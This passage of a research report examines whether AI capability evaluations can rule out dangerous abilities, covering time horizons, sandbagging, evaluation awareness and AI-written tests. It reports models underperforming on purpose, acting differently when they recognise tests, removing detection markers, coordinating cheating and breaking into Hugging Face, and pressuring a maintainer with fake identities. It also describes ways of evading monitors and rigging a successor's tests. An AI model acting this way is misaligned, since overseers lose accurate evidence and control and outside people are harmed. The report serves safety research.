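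### Time horizons

A percentage score cannot rise above 100, but tasks can always be made longer, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a model by its 50 percent time horizon. This is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. It measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the model's working time, which is often much shorter than a person's.

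METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first estimates how long an expert needs for each task. It then uses each model's successes and failures to fit a curve showing how the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that probability is 50 percent.

Time horizons have no upper limit, but the tasks originally used to measure them mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to a February progress report (METR, 2026). METR had just enlarged the task suite by 34 percent (METR, 2026), but it was still nearly saturated by March, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The estimated time horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, which is equivalent to more than a year of progress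 if horizons double every four months.

Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of older models changed less. The times recorded for humans are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so the chart is much better evidence of the speed of progress than of the limit of a particular model's ability.

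### What the re-analysis of 228 tasks found

METR's curve assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount every time its human length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used a version of the Rasch model:

log-odds of success = ability − β × difficulty

Here β is a constant that all the systems share. Each task's difficulty is a flexible function of its human time, plus variation for the individual task and for its family of similar tasks.

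The function was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a half-hour task was barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible models also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

This improvement was mostly for older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the different statistical models produced nearly the same results, so better statistics can't make up for the lack of hard tasks.

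Repeating the same tasks adds little information, because a model usually either can do a task or can't. If runs were independent, about 60 percent of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83 percent were.

The human completion times are less reliable than they appear. METR typically has about four people try each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 percent of the tasks, too few people succeeded or the times were unusable, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

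### Beyond the longest tasks

The tasks in this data end at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the line continues the same way beyond that. If it flattened again, a model that could manage 30-hour tasks might also manage much longer ones. A developer that used 30-hour tasks as the trigger for precautions would then have a smaller safety buffer than it thought.

The shape of each model's success curve matters just as much. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that an early analysis found METR's data fit a constant chance of failure per minute of human work. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls more slowly for long tasks. The table below compares the two curves for an imaginary model with a horizon of 12 hours. The logistic curve assumes that the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

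| Length of task | Constant chance of failure | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 18% | 29% |
| 160 hours (a month's work) | 0.01% | 7% |

The two curves stay within five percentage points of each other for tasks of up to 12 hours. For a task that takes a month, the first predicts one success in 10,000 attempts and the second predicts one in 14. A developer could use the first curve to argue that its model lacks the ability, but not the second. At the error rates used earlier, it would take about 95 30-hour tasks to tell the curves apart. If four experts attempted each task, that would require more than 11,000 hours of work.

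Testing the parts of a long task separately doesn't avoid the problem. Zhao gave two open models tasks made up of many small steps, then versions with twice as many steps. In all four experiments, accuracy fell even on the opening steps that both versions shared. The longer lists the models had to work with caused the largest part of the drop. Multiplying the success rates of separate parts would therefore overestimate success on the whole task, at least for tasks like these. An overestimate is the safer error when certifying that a model lacks an ability. But a scaffold that splits a long job into short ones might avoid the drop in accuracy, and a test of the whole job would then underestimate what the model can do.

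### Whether testers can keep writing harder tests

Testers can always write harder tests, and METR did so in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information.

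A harder test isn't necessarily better at ruling out a dangerous ability, because failure only rules the ability out if any system that had it would pass. When the best model solved 5 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4, that score didn't show that it was unable to replace an entry-level AI researcher, since most entry-level researchers would presumably fail those problems too. Useful tasks must be hard enough for the model to fail but easy enough for any system with the ability to pass, and the range of such tasks shrinks as models approach the threshold. If a model can do everything an entry-level researcher can do, no valid test will rule it out.

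Testers can also make a test harder by changing its threshold. In Anthropic's trial on virology protocols, an average below 4.5 critical failures out of 18 was originally meant to count as an important warning. After consulting experts, Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considered closer to what a real project would require. This didn't affect the result for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6, but the later average of 4.3 with Mythos Preview would have crossed the original threshold. The new threshold may well be better, but outsiders have more reason to trust a change if the developer makes it long before any model comes close to the threshold.

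Timing four people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take 200 person-months, not counting the work of writing the tasks and checking the answers. METR can estimate the times instead, as it did for some of the new tasks, but that makes the human times less accurate where the scale matters most.

The tests also wear out. If a model's odds on a given task double every four months, its success rate goes from 10 to 90 percent in about two years. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 5 to nearly 98 percent in 14 months. A suite that takes a year to build may have lost much of its useful life before anyone runs it, unless its authors aim well beyond current models. (Testers could use AI to write tasks faster, but that creates problems of its own.)

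### Judgment as a remaining limit

Current models are weaker at work that no program can check. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, Anthropic's staff said Opus 4.6 had the "raw power" for entry-level research but lacked taste and struggled to revise its plans.

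The difference is probably related to training. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and reward the right ones. It warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

Reports from inside companies also suggest that models have limits the standard tests miss. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those OpenAI and Google report for their own work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. The true gap may be much smaller, since Zhao cites an analysis in which allowing for differences between tasks of the same length moved the 80 percent horizon about tenfold. But even a gap of three or four times would mean that passing a saturated test is poor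 evidence that a model can do the real job.

So judgment tasks are probably the best place to look for a limit now. They are expensive because experts have to score every answer, and the experts may disagree. The limit is also moving. METR describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably clear that bar without being one METR would want to use.

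A model that fails tests of judgment could still be dangerous. METR pointed out, in discussing Anthropic's staff survey, that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers. Failure on these tasks is good evidence that a model can't replace a researcher, but much weaker evidence that it can't double the pace of research.

### What would settle the question

To test how much a model speeds up research, testers have to measure what people achieve with it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Scores like this can keep rising after models pass every pass-or-fail test. But the pilot covered a single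 task with an easily measured result and compared two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how far either is from doubling the pace of a whole laboratory.

The claim that a model can't replace an entry-level researcher is easier to test. Suppose a laboratory finds five month-long assignments that entry-level researchers complete 80 percent of the time. A model that could replace those researchers would fail all five with probability 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000, if the assignments are independent. Five failures with the best available scaffold would be strong evidence that the model can't replace them, but far too few to establish the limit of 1 in 100 in the claim about Model M. Having four people try each assignment would take 20 person-months, which a large laboratory can afford.

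The difficult part is finding assignments that researchers usually complete and the model does not, with scoring that both sides accept in advance. If a laboratory searches hard and can't find five such assignments, it should stop claiming that tests rule out the ability.

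## Whether the system shows its full ability when tested

Suppose a laboratory gives its model five assignments, each a month long, that researchers usually complete, and the model fails all of them. The model may be unable to do the work. Or it may be able to do the work but have failed because the testers used a poor scaffold or asked in the wrong way, or because it was sandbagging, meaning it deliberately underperformed.

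In an experiment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A weaker model doing its best could also score 68.9 percent, so someone who saw only that score couldn't tell whether the model was holding back.

Weak elicitation can be just as hard to spot. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in one set-up, when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a tester's prompt to Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Only a separate log recorded the switch, so a tester who didn't search it would have scored Opus 4.8's answer as Fable 5's.

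### What withholding does to the bound

Suppose a system succeeds with probability p when it tries, but withholds the ability in a share a of trials. Testers then see a success with probability p(1 − a) per trial, so the zero-event bound applies to that product instead of to p. After 520 clean trials the product is below 0.57 percent, which means that

p < 0.57% / (1 − a)

| Share of trials withheld (a) | Limit on p after 520 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a limit of 1% |
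|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57% | 299 |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 598 |
| 0.9 | 5.7% | 2,995 |
| 0.99 | 57% | 29,956 |
| 1 | none | no number is enough |

Testers can't work out how many trials are enough without knowing a, the probability that the system withholds the ability, and clean trials can't reveal a. A million clean trials show that p(1 − a) is below about 3 in a million, where p is the probability that the system succeeds when it tries. That is true both of a system that can't do the task and of one that can do it every time but always withholds.

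Even a small chance of consistent withholding limits how much a test can reduce the odds that a system has the ability. Suppose testers think there is a 5 percent chance that a system with the ability would withhold it throughout the test. The system would then have at least a 5 percent chance of producing a clean result, however long the test is, so a clean result can cut the odds that the ability is present by a factor of 20 at most. With 299 trials and p at 1 percent, the factor is about 10. If a release decision requires a factor of 100, the chance of consistent withholding has to be below 1 percent, and the developer needs some other evidence for that.

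A positive control can mislead if it is a cooperative model. In the earlier example, one failed expert campaign cut the odds of danger by a factor of nine. If the new system withholds its ability in half of all campaigns, the detection rate falls from 90 percent to 45, and one failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.6. Campaigns on the cooperative control would still show a detection rate of 90 percent. A better control would be a model that has a known ability and hides it.

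### Whether models recognise tests

A system that withholds an ability only during tests has to recognise when it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can do this. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. A transcript's suspicion score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

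They then calculated how often a random test transcript got a higher score than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

The result shows what models can recognise when asked directly, which may be more than they notice unprompted. It also depends on the questions, since a set chosen for one model could lower another's result by up to 0.08. Finally, it assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested, and a model that hides its other abilities might hide this one too.

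If recognition is this imperfect, a system can withhold only so much in tests without also failing at ordinary work. Suppose the suspicion scores for tests and real use follow two bell curves of equal width. At an AUC of 0.89, a system that withheld an ability in 5 percent of real requests could withhold it in about 54 percent of test trials. The limit on p after 520 clean trials would then rise from 0.57 percent to about 1.2 percent, which is tolerable. But some test suites are much easier to recognise than the average transcript, and a system could withhold everything on one subject without recognising tests at all.

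Developers more often report how frequently a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found this in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a figure of 16 percent for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. But when Apollo tested Astra, it put GPT-5.5 at 27.7 percent, so numbers from different reports are hard to compare.

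These counts are also minimums, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. Apollo therefore didn't treat Sol's low figure as clearly good news. Sol may have been less aware of the tests, or its awareness may have been harder to see.

### Whether recognition changes what they do

A model can recognize that it is being tested and still do its best. To check whether this recognition affects its behaviour, testers can change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task in which models often used an illegitimate shortcut and added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, the share barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent.

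This quick experiment used a single task and measured a tendency, not an ability. Still, it suggests that sensitivity to tests can change a lot from one version to the next, so a developer can't assume that a new model will be as cooperative as the old one.

Anthropic looks for the same effect in its models' internal activity. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect was or which way it went. The direction matters in a capability test because a model that recognises the test might underperform, but it might also cheat and score higher than its ability warrants.

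The direct evidence of sandbagging comes from scenarios that researchers built to provoke it. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 would underperform to avoid losing capabilities that it needed for a long-term goal. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy didn't drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. In a different sandbagging test, Sol completely misunderstood the purpose in about 70 percent of samples, so a good result there is weak evidence of how the model would behave if it understood the test.

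*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test for sandbagging that doesn't require knowing a model's true ability on dangerous tasks. Testers give the model ordinary data-analysis questions and tell it that a high score would mark it as dangerous and lead to retraining. They can then compare its score with its score on the same questions without that claim. A lower score with the claim would show that the model is willing to sandbag, but not that it did so on any real test of a dangerous ability.

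Developers also search test transcripts for signs of sandbagging. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher checked the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging. If the grader detects every case, the zero-event bound implies that at most 0.3 percent of such transcripts contain explicit sandbagging. If it detects only one case in ten, the limit is 3 percent. Anthropic acknowledged that this check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that Opus 4.6 didn't put into words. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no sandbagging by Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 either.

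Nobody knows how many cases such monitoring misses in practice. OpenAI tested its own monitors by telling Astra to underperform covertly and concluded that it would probably not catch such behaviour reliably.

### A blind search for hidden abilities

To measure how well people can detect sandbagging, researchers need models they know are sandbagging. The experiment by Taylor and colleagues partly tested this kind of detection. One team hid abilities behind a password, and a second team received five models without knowing which ones had hidden abilities. The second team had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could train them. For comparison, it also had a small model that it knew was not sandbagging.

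| Model | What it really did | Testers' confidence that it was sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | withheld on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | withheld only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the testers were right only about Oak. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that Cedar was the only one that should be released. With training they got two of the five right, which is still slightly worse than guessing. (The rules rewarded confident answers, so the percentages are probably exaggerated.)

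The mistake about Yew shows how much judgments of sandbagging depend on what people expect. Yew was a copy of the small honest model, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The testers expected a bigger model to do better, so they found Yew's failures suspicious. Cedar failed in the same ways as a real weaker model, as the first team had trained it to do, so reading its answers turned up nothing odd.

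Training on one correct demonstration finally exposed Cedar. It would have exposed Oak too, but the testers ran out of time before they could train Oak on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues trained it afterwards, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. The training had evidently taught Oak something new as well as bringing out what it already knew. Training also raised the honest Baobab's score on a set of science questions by 10 points.

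This contest was deliberately hard. In an easier trial round, the first team put much less effort into fooling the testers. The testers caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading its answers, grew moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no honest models.

### Looking inside the model

Testers with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. In the blind contest, the second team trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell honest statements from dishonest ones using these activations. The probe correctly gave Cedar high scores for deception across many tasks. But it also reacted to harmless habits that the first team had trained into some models, such as overusing double negatives, so the testers didn't trust it enough to act on its scores.

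Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, went further and changed the activations. They recorded a model's activations while it answered honestly and while it withheld its ability, and used the average difference to define a direction. Then they shifted the withholding model's activations along that direction to their position during honest answers. In eleven models with password locks, this recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the missing accuracy, about as much as further training does. The method also worked on a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to answer incorrectly whenever the text suggested an evaluation.

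In the model studied most closely, accuracy barely moved until the shift had covered about 60 percent of the distance, and then it jumped. A smaller shift would have recovered almost nothing, so a failed attempt of this kind is poor evidence that a model has no hidden ability.

The method also has to match how the model came to withhold its abilities. A direction that Le and colleagues found using school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects. But a direction from a model prompted to underperform didn't work on a model trained to underperform. None of their fixed adjustments worked on models with circuit-breaking, a safety technique that reroutes internal activity. And the method needs examples of the model being honest, which are hard to get if nobody knows whether it ever has been.

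Probes have a similar weakness. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that they work differently from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception. In 2024, adding random noise to a model's weights seemed a promising way to disrupt sandbagging, but it failed on all eleven of Le and colleagues' locked models.

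An outside tester who can only send prompts can't use any of these methods. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) surveys five approaches to detection. Adding noise requires access to the model's weights, and probes require access to its internals. In the blind contest, methods that look only at accuracy failed against models that imitated weaker ones.

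### How worried to be now

There is a good case that sandbagging isn't distorting today's results much. Models keep passing dangerous-capability tests, which we wouldn't expect if they were hiding dangerous abilities. Astra, for example, did so well in cybersecurity that OpenAI placed it in its highest risk category. Widespread sandbagging would also have to look consistent across many tests, and Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that a model would have to be quite a lot smarter to hide it from so many different tests and people. When researchers have deliberately hidden an ability, training on the right task has usually brought it back.

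None of this rules out a model that behaves like Oak and withholds its ability on one subject. Mowshowitz also thinks a misaligned model could pass all the evaluations using fairly simple strategies, if it happened to settle on them during training.

The case for worry rests more on the trend across models. Newer models recognise tests better, and they may also be getting better at underperforming. When OpenAI told models to underperform on an internal software benchmark, Astra did but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative to testers, because models can work out more without writing it down, which could include their plans. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol.

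Training will probably become less useful as a check, too. When testers have no correct demonstrations, they have to rely on reinforcement learning, which can't work if the system withholds the ability in every trial, because there are no successes to reward.

Time is another limit. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of those days. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, given how often Astra mentioned being in a test.

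### Evidence that would decide the matter

The most useful missing number is how often a complete testing procedure recovers an ability from a model known to be hiding it. In the main blind contest, training could recover the ability in both sandbaggers, but two successes out of two are compatible with a true recovery rate as low as 22 percent. Showing that the rate is at least 90 percent takes 29 recoveries in a row. The models should come from several developers and have learned to hide abilities in different ways, because Le and colleagues found that a method can work on one kind of model and fail on another. Testers should also include honest models to measure false alarms.

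For a new model, a developer could run the same dangerous tasks under conditions that should change the scores only if the model is sandbagging. It could vary whether the prompt includes a warning that a high score has bad consequences, suppress the model's internal signs of test awareness, and compare scores before and after training on a correct demonstration. Scores that hardly moved would be decent evidence that a is small. A 35-point jump after one demonstration would be a strong reason to suspect sandbagging, but a 10-point jump could easily come from a model that isn't sandbagging.

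Even these comparisons can't rule out a system that withholds an ability under every condition, including after training. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that checking this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide. With such access, outsiders could look for the point in training when an ability stopped showing up in the scores and examine what the developer was rewarding then.

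## How long a result stays valid and who writes the next test

A test result describes the system as it was when tested. Even if the tasks were hard enough and the model performed as well as it could, the result becomes less informative as the developer improves the model or its tools, or builds the next model in the series. A claim that an ability is absent therefore needs an expiry date, which a developer can estimate from the size of its safety buffer and the pace of progress.

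### How quickly a buffer runs out

Suppose a developer takes precautions at a level of ability that is six months of ordinary progress below the dangerous one. If progress runs at s times the ordinary pace, the buffer lasts 6/s months, so three months at twice the pace and two months at three times. It lasts less if the pace is itself rising. If the pace starts at s and doubles every D months, a buffer of B months lasts

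t = D · log₂(1 + B ln 2/(sD))

| Pace of progress | A 6-month buffer lasts | A 24-month buffer lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 months | 24 months |
| Twice as fast | 3 months | 12 months |
| Three times as fast | 2 months | 8 months |
| Twice as fast, doubling again every year | 2.8 months | 9.1 months |
| Twice as fast, doubling again every six months | 2.6 months | 7.5 months |

A rising pace makes little difference over a short buffer. Even the fastest rise in the table takes only about two weeks off the three months, but it takes four and a half months off the longer buffer. Acceleration is therefore a greater risk for a developer that relies on a large buffer and infrequent tests.

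The buffer must also cover the time between tests, I, and the time from collecting the evidence to acting on it, L, because a system could move past the trigger just after a test. The developer is therefore safe only if s(I + L) is no more than B. With a six-month buffer, progress at twice the ordinary pace and one month between collecting the evidence and acting on it, tests can be at most two months apart.

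Anthropic's Risk Reports are due every three to six months. If progress doubled in speed, up to a year's worth at the ordinary pace could happen between reports. The 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model would be fast enough, but only if the company notices the risk. OpenAI reviews a model before staff use it and again before release, but these reviews wouldn't catch a model that stays in staff use for months while people improve its scaffold.

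Outside review takes even longer. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report 16 weeks after the date the report covered. If AI progress had run at twice its ordinary pace, that delay alone would have used up a six-month buffer.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best public evidence on the current pace comes from METR, which examined Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Its only payment was free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI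 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

The public estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR's team had some internal disagreements about this.

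METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times its original level.

The cause of the faster pace affects how long the next test result will stay valid. A better training method may raise the pace once, while AI that speeds up AI research could raise it again with each new model. METR did not find that a shortage of computing power or data was holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

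Cotra points out that faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new pace. She estimates that AI may now need to make researchers about ten times as fast to keep overall progress at double its old rate. Anthropic's staff informally put their speedup at about twelve times. She still thinks it is reasonable to expect the acceleration to compound, but a doubled pace could fall back if AI's contribution stopped growing.

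Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted material that includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed two conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR could lose access in future if it criticises the redactions.

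### The sceptical reading

Anthropic may have caught up with a change that OpenAI made earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page of comments begun in 2024) points out that Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length with reinforcement learning. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. The rate for Anthropic's models roughly doubled only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, one might expect the leading models to be improving at four times the original rate. Instead, each company has doubled its rate once, and nobody credits coding agents for OpenAI's doubling, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough.

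This is a serious alternative, and some of METR's own findings fit it. Including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the later rise would look steeper than it was. METR's case against the alternative depends largely on redacted evidence, so readers have to decide how far to trust its judgment.

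A sudden jump could also explain part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the data from public models alone could support that idea, but the data from internal models rule it out. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

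These estimates give a six-month buffer quite different lifetimes:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | A 6-month buffer lasts |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 3.2 months |
| Its 95 percent interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 2.1 to 4 months |
| Its alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | 2.1 to 5.5 months |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 | 4.3 months |
| dprkay's slope after the jump | 1.63 | 3.7 months |

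Even most of the sceptical estimates would shorten the buffer by weeks or months. The main disagreement is about whether the pace will keep rising. A developer can mostly ignore it when planning the next test, but not when planning for the next two years. The jump is harder to plan for because a single new model could use up the whole buffer between two tests, however often the developer runs them.

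All these figures come from tasks that a program or another model can score. If progress on messier work is slower, a finding that a model can't direct a research programme might stay valid longer than one that it can't break into a network. Giving both results the same expiry date therefore makes little sense.

### Tests that AI systems write

The faster models improve, the sooner someone has to write new tests. METR's January 2026 extension of its task suite raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but about two months later the suite was nearly saturated again.

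The main argument for having AI systems write tests is speed. They can produce thousands of tasks quickly, and they work at the same pace as the research they help with. In a laboratory where models do most of the research, they may also identify new abilities to test for before human testers do.

A model and the AI that tests it may miss the same methods of attack, especially if one is a version of the other. In a capability test, this may not matter for the model being tested, because it probably won't use a method it can't think of. The omission does matter for a stronger successor, or for a human attacker who knows the method and needs help with only one step.

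Tasks that are impossible or have wrong answer keys seem dangerous, because the model being tested will fail them and its failures will look like evidence that it lacks the ability. Suppose an AI author writes a suite of 299 tasks and the model fails them all, but half of the tasks can't be solved. Only about 150 of the failures count, so the upper bound on the success rate is 2 percent instead of 1. An author from the same family of models might miss its own mistakes when it checks the tasks, so a person or a positive control has to solve at least a sample of them.

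A misaligned model that writes its successor's tests could also bias the result. It could write tasks that the successor will fail for irrelevant reasons, leave out the tasks the successor would do best on, or put a subtle feature in every task so that the successor recognises the test. None of METR's evidence shows a model doing this, but a developer creates an incentive for it by using a model's tests to decide whether to trust the next version.

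So far the models have mostly lacked the skill to design useful evaluations. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but this doesn't show that the models can never produce a useful one. If there had been 20 independent designs, for example, the zero-event bound would still allow a success rate as high as 14 percent. A laboratory could ask for hundreds of designs and keep the few good ones. If one in 50 were useful and an expert needed an hour to judge each, finding a useful evaluation would take about 50 hours of expert time, which may be less time than designing one from scratch.

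That would work only if experts could recognise a good design quickly. The newest models are close to METR's bar, which makes the reviewers' job harder, because a design that looks good but has a hidden fault takes longer to reject than an obviously bad one.

A more modest use of AI is to have people decide what to measure and models write the individual tasks. If the tasks resemble each other, as the rule-generated questions in *DiagnosticIQ* did, this increases the number of tasks much more than the amount of evidence.

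### Systems that interfere with their own tests

A system that can change its own software may also be able to change the test. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrote itself to score higher, removed the markers its developers used to detect made-up tool results, and so did well on the check without fixing the problem.

OpenAI's models went much further when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to CSIS's timeline, the trouble started weeks earlier, when OpenAI accidentally gave models in training some impossible tasks and the models used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI discovered this when the coordination caused an outage. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the break-ins.

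Cheating usually raises a score, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm than a false certification. A break-in is also strong evidence of the ability to break in. The communication channel is a bigger problem for certifying absence, because the zero-event bound assumes independent trials. If agents can leave messages for each other, 299 trials may be closer to one long trial. Agents that can coordinate to pass a test could also agree to fail it on purpose, which would hide a dangerous ability.

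The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes running one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny reports that, in an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software project's volunteer maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

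AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming most of its work, it tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs the tests and their surroundings, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed that work around October 1, more than nine weeks after the incident. If AI were progressing at twice its ordinary pace, it would have made over four months of ordinary progress in that time.

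Real-time monitoring can itself have flaws. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected production.

These precautions also widen the elicitation gap. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it. A model that fails a test offline might still succeed for an attacker who lets it look things up. CSIS accepts that safe tests shouldn't reproduce real conditions perfectly and asks evaluators to disclose the difference. A saved copy of useful websites would close some of the gap without letting agents contact anyone, but it wouldn't help test attacks that depend on deceiving live people.

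### Rules for a suite that keeps growing

If systems change quickly and learn about their tests, a test suite has to keep growing, and no fixed test can correctly judge every possible change anyway. But a developer that can add any task or change any score after seeing the results can get whatever answer it wants, so the developer needs rules for extending the suite.

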